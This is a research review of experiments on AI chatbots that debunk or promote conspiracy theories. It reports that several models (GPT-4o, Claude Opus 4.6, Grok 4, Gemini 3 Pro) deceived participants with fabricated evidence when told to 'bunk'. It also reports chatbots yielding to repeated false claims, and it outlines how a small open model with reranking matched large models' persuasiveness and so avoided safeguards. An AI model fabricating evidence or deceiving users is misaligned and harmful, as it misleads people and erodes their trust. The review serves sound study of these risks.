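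The follow-ups measured belief in other conspiracy theories instead of the original ones, with mixed results. Two months after the Trump experiment, 270 of the believers answered questions about a second attempt on Trump's life. The odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high in the debunking group. A month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking group was no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The group's belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once Costello, Rabb and colleagues adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

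**Election fraud.** The smallest effects came from the study of Republicans, most of whom had voted for Trump in 2020. Its first experiment tested whether arguments work better when the AI also tailors them to a person's values. The AI received a summary of each participant's stated values and had to work it in subtly. In the main analysis in *Dialogues on Democracy*, this version lowered certainty by 2.2 points more than bare contradiction did (not statistically significant), while the version tailored only to the participant's information lowered it by 4.1 points. The difference between the two tailored versions was not significant either, so the experiment provides no evidence that adding values helps.

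The 2024 experiments found an effect more than twice as large for claims of election fraud. Part of the difference may come from the sample, since the later study recruited only Republicans, from the less attentive Lucid panel. The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that people with the strongest initial belief in fraud changed the most, but their ratings could also fall the furthest.

An independent University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found that participants' views changed little. Its author took this as a sign that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in distrust or partisan identity. But only 15 people had the debunking conversation, so the margin of error would be about as large as the effect the study was meant to detect.

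**Beliefs shared with friends and family.** In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than control even among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from people close to them. The effect was 9.8 points for theories that participants considered very important to their view of the world and 14.7 points for less important ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both results make it less likely that the method works only on casual beliefs.

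### Asking questions instead of giving evidence

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024), a study by an independent team, tested a chatbot that offered no facts. The chatbot was based on street epistemology, a style of conversation that explores how someone came to a belief without arguing against it. It asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then for their doubts about it. Two other groups wrote down either their reasons or their doubts without a chatbot. The survey had 2,036 American participants, and the researchers focused on those who rated a theory at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

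Belief fell significantly in all three groups, and the chatbot did no better than the writing tasks. Writing about doubts also weakened belief in ordinary statements about food, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Reflecting on a belief may therefore make people less sure of it, whether or not it is true.

Even this may overstate the effect of reflection, because every group in the study did some kind of reflection task. Without a group that only rated its beliefs twice, there is no way to separate that effect from regression to the mean.

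The chatbot and the writing tasks had no significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events. But in the 2024 experiments, the debunking dialogue lowered belief even among the most conspiracy-minded participants. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different scales and samples, but it fits the finding that an AI persuades much less when it can't use evidence.

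## The same method used to promote conspiracy theories

In the 2024 experiments, the AI almost always argued for the truth. Its success might have depended on that, or it might have come from persuasive skill that works just as well for falsehoods. Costello and colleagues called this a key open question in their paper, and there are plausible arguments both ways. True claims usually have better evidence behind them, and people tend to respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But an AI that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can't easily check it during a conversation.

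Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a larger team that included all three of the original researchers, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either against the theory or for it. The researchers call arguing for it "bunking". Because participants in both groups started out undecided, they could move in either direction, which makes the two effects comparable. The design can't show whether an AI could win over someone who firmly rejects a theory, or make a believer more certain.

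### When the AI is allowed to lie

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the researchers told the AI that it could make up evidence, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Study 3 used the standard version with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments.

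| | Rise in belief after bunking, in points (95% confidence interval) | Fall in belief after debunking, in points (95% confidence interval) | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed (1,092 people) | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard version (814 people) | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
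| Study 3: truth constraint (818 people) | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the AI was allowed to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them, and the difference was not statistically significant in Study 1 or Study 2. The experiments had no control group, so any general drift in ratings would inflate one effect and shrink the other. A gap of a point or two is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

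OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. One participant in Study 2 rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour at 49 before a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and at 99 afterwards.

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In Study 1, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group, and the pattern was similar in Study 4. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the rating scale could explain part of the gap. Average belief started at 55, so ratings had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

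Participants also seemed to like the bunking AI more. In Study 1, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. However, the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies contradicts its abstract by describing evaluations as higher after debunking. Either way, participants did not penalise the AI much for misleading them.

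After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone in the bunking groups that the AI might have lied, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant with the chemtrails theory ended at 10. Conditions were favourable because the correction came within minutes, addressed each false claim and included an admission of deceit, whereas someone misled outside a study might never receive a correction.

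The researchers did not test whether the effects of bunking lasted for weeks. This would have been difficult because they had an ethical duty to correct participants' beliefs, and a later survey would have measured the corrected beliefs. The effects of debunking lasted two months, but it is not known whether beliefs created by bunking last as long.

### Why a truth constraint weakens one side more

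With the truth constraint, bunking lost more than 60% of its effect, while debunking worked about as well as before. The likely reason is that bunking had relied more on falsehoods. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false. Standard GPT-4o's claims were already nearly all accurate when it was debunking, so the constraint changed little there, but it had to give up many of its claims when bunking. False claims also seem to have added nothing to debunking, since the version without safeguards made more of them in Study 1 and was no more persuasive.

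The constraint made the AI less effective at promoting conspiracy theories in two ways. In 14.8% of bunking conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the AI often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When the AI did comply, its arguments were about 64% as effective as in Study 2. The researchers attribute the overall drop in effectiveness largely to non-compliance, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half.

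The researchers did not randomly assign people to an AI with or without the constraint, so these comparisons are between separate samples. Participants in Study 3 were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies. But debunking had similar effects in all three samples, so the Study 3 participants were probably not harder to persuade.

Even under the constraint, bunking raised belief by 4.6 points. False claims that slipped through probably don't explain all of the increase, because belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering. For example, it could correctly say that the CIA once ran secret mind-control experiments and let the user infer that chemtrails are another secret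 experiment.

The constraint is also only a line in the instructions, so it applies only when someone chooses to include it. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, not as a defence against someone determined to mislead.

### Newer models and social media posts

Study 4 tested whether more advanced models would refuse to promote conspiracy theories without being told to stick to the truth. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time, and again allowed the models to invent evidence.

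| Model | Bunking conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of the conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people assigned to be misled ended up believing it less. The other three models, Claude, Grok and Gemini, mostly complied and had larger effects than GPT-4o. When debunking, they lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points, respectively. GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, but making a model more capable does not automatically make it resist them. Among the three that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, so making more false claims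 did not clearly make a model more persuasive.

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to cause people to publish conspiracy theories. After debunking, the share of participants who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, the share who would probably post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

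Among conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as bunking on what people said they would post. The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. This difference is the clearest advantage for truth in the four studies, although it concerns intentions rather than actual posts. It also has little bearing on propaganda campaigns, whose organizers can post false claims themselves without first persuading anyone.

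### Accuracy in political persuasion

The largest study of AI persuasion so far found a similar conflict between persuasiveness and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and argue for positions on 707 political issues. They measured how much people's agreement changed on a 100-point scale and checked 466,769 of the AI's claims. The figures below come from the preprint, but the abstract of the version published in Science reaches the same conclusions.

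The researchers tested eight persuasive strategies, and telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

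The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it persuaded no better than a model told to use facts. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could not show much about the effect of lying on a large scale.

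This seems to conflict with Study 3, where restricting falsehoods made bunking much weaker. This may be because the two studies used different kinds of questions. On a policy issue, an AI can usually find true evidence for either side, so it does not need to lie. There is much less true evidence for a faked moon landing. If so, truth has a persuasive advantage mainly when the evidence strongly favors one side, and only over an opponent who can't make evidence up.

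The political study also provides the closest evidence of how long the effects of bunking might last. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their political opinions. This shows that AI persuasion can outlast the conversation even when the aim is not to correct an error, although the study measured opinions on policy rather than belief in conspiracy theories.

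### The argument for supplying accurate rebuttals widely

Some researchers find the DebunkBot result hopeful. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence "matters much more than we thought it did", provided it relates to what a person believes. If so, AI could cheaply supply relevant evidence to very large numbers of people. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that Science published alongside the original paper, Bago and Bonnefon (2024) wrote that a method for correcting false beliefs on a large scale might be within reach. They compared the drop in belief of about 16 points with drops of one to six points from earlier exercises in analytical thinking.

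The 2026 experiments support part of this argument. Debunking worked with new models and with people who were only uncertain, which partly answers Bago and Bonnefon's concern that it might work only on elaborate, well-rehearsed beliefs. But the same experiments show that people respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true, so their responsiveness is good news only when the evidence is sound.

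In the political study, giving the AI information about a participant, such as their demographics or initial opinions, increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. This raises a question about the emphasis on tailoring, but it does not contradict the DebunkBot findings, because participants in every version of the conversation could state their own objections and get an answer. The result suggests that responding to what participants say matters more than giving the AI information about them.

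Bago and Bonnefon also saw delivery as the main obstacle, partly because conspiracy believers often distrust scientific institutions. They pointed out that short summaries in search results, which the original researchers had suggested, would lose the length and specificity that seem to make the dialogues work. The general fact list had a weak effect in the Trump and Kirk experiments, which supports the concern about specificity.

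They also thought that users might block AI accounts that reply to conspiracy posts. Rand's team has since built a version for the social network Bluesky that partly avoids this problem. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that it checks a post when someone tags the bot, so at least one person in the conversation has asked for the reply.

Bago and Bonnefon suggested working through friends and relatives, who could encourage a believer to try the AI or use it themselves to prepare for a discussion. Rand similarly advises friends and relatives to use the chatbot with the believer, preferably in the same room. This approach relies on existing trust, but none of the experiments has tested it.

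### The same capacity in other hands

The opposing argument is that whoever writes the AI's instructions decides how this capacity is used. The 2024 paper and Bago and Bonnefon's commentary warned that an AI without proper safeguards could talk people into dubious beliefs, and the bunking experiments confirmed it. Three of the four advanced models complied in most conversations. Users had no obvious way to tell which kind of AI they were talking to, and in Study 1 they rated the bunking and debunking versions as about equally unbiased.

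A conversational style may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking its claims made people more sceptical.

This danger would shrink considerably if every developer made models behave like GPT-5.2, but people could still use other models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A second model then picked the one likely to be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore avoid the large companies' safeguards.

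Propagandists also have to get people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long conversations full of information persuade best, but that it is unclear how many people would choose to have them outside a paid study. Propagandists may have an easier time than debunkers, because an AI that agrees with someone's suspicions is more pleasant to talk to than one that disputes them. The corrections at the end of the bunking experiments show that such persuasion can be reversed, but a propagandist would have no reason to provide them.

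### Chatbots that nobody has told to debunk

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory use an ordinary commercial product that lacks the instructions DebunkBot and the bunking AI received. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) posed as casually curious users and asked seven such chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of answers to leading questions, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, and in 73% of answers to neutral ones.

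The results varied by chatbot and topic. Perplexity was the most consistent at countering theories, while Google's Gemini often declined to discuss politics. Grok's "Fun Mode", which was meant to be edgy, joked about the theories, treated them as open questions and pointed users to websites that promoted them. Most of the chatbots firmly rejected theories about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birthplace but were noncommittal about the Kennedy assassination. The researchers think companies have focused on the topics most likely to embarrass them, but accept that some questions about the assassination remain open.

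A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), points in a similar direction. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The stories were recent propaganda rather than established conspiracy theories, so the chatbots had less existing material to draw on.

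The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, which matters for the proposal to debunk through search. They refuted most false stories but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that some answers counted as failures still gave useful context. NPR describes a Meta AI answer that presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real reporting and mentioned no doubts until the sixth paragraph.

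Chatbots may have improved since 2025, but the figures are not directly comparable because the later test with NPR used different questions and fewer chatbots. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims in the news and found that they debunked 60% and repeated false information in 28% of their answers. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that NewsGuard found later that year that chatbots had stopped declining to answer and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news.

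FitzGerald and colleagues asked each question only once, whereas a committed believer would probably argue back. Rand warned in The Wall Street Journal that commercial chatbots are also designed to please their users, and that it is unclear how often they do this instead of correcting them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven language models agreed with a false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses when users kept repeating it, and that some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.
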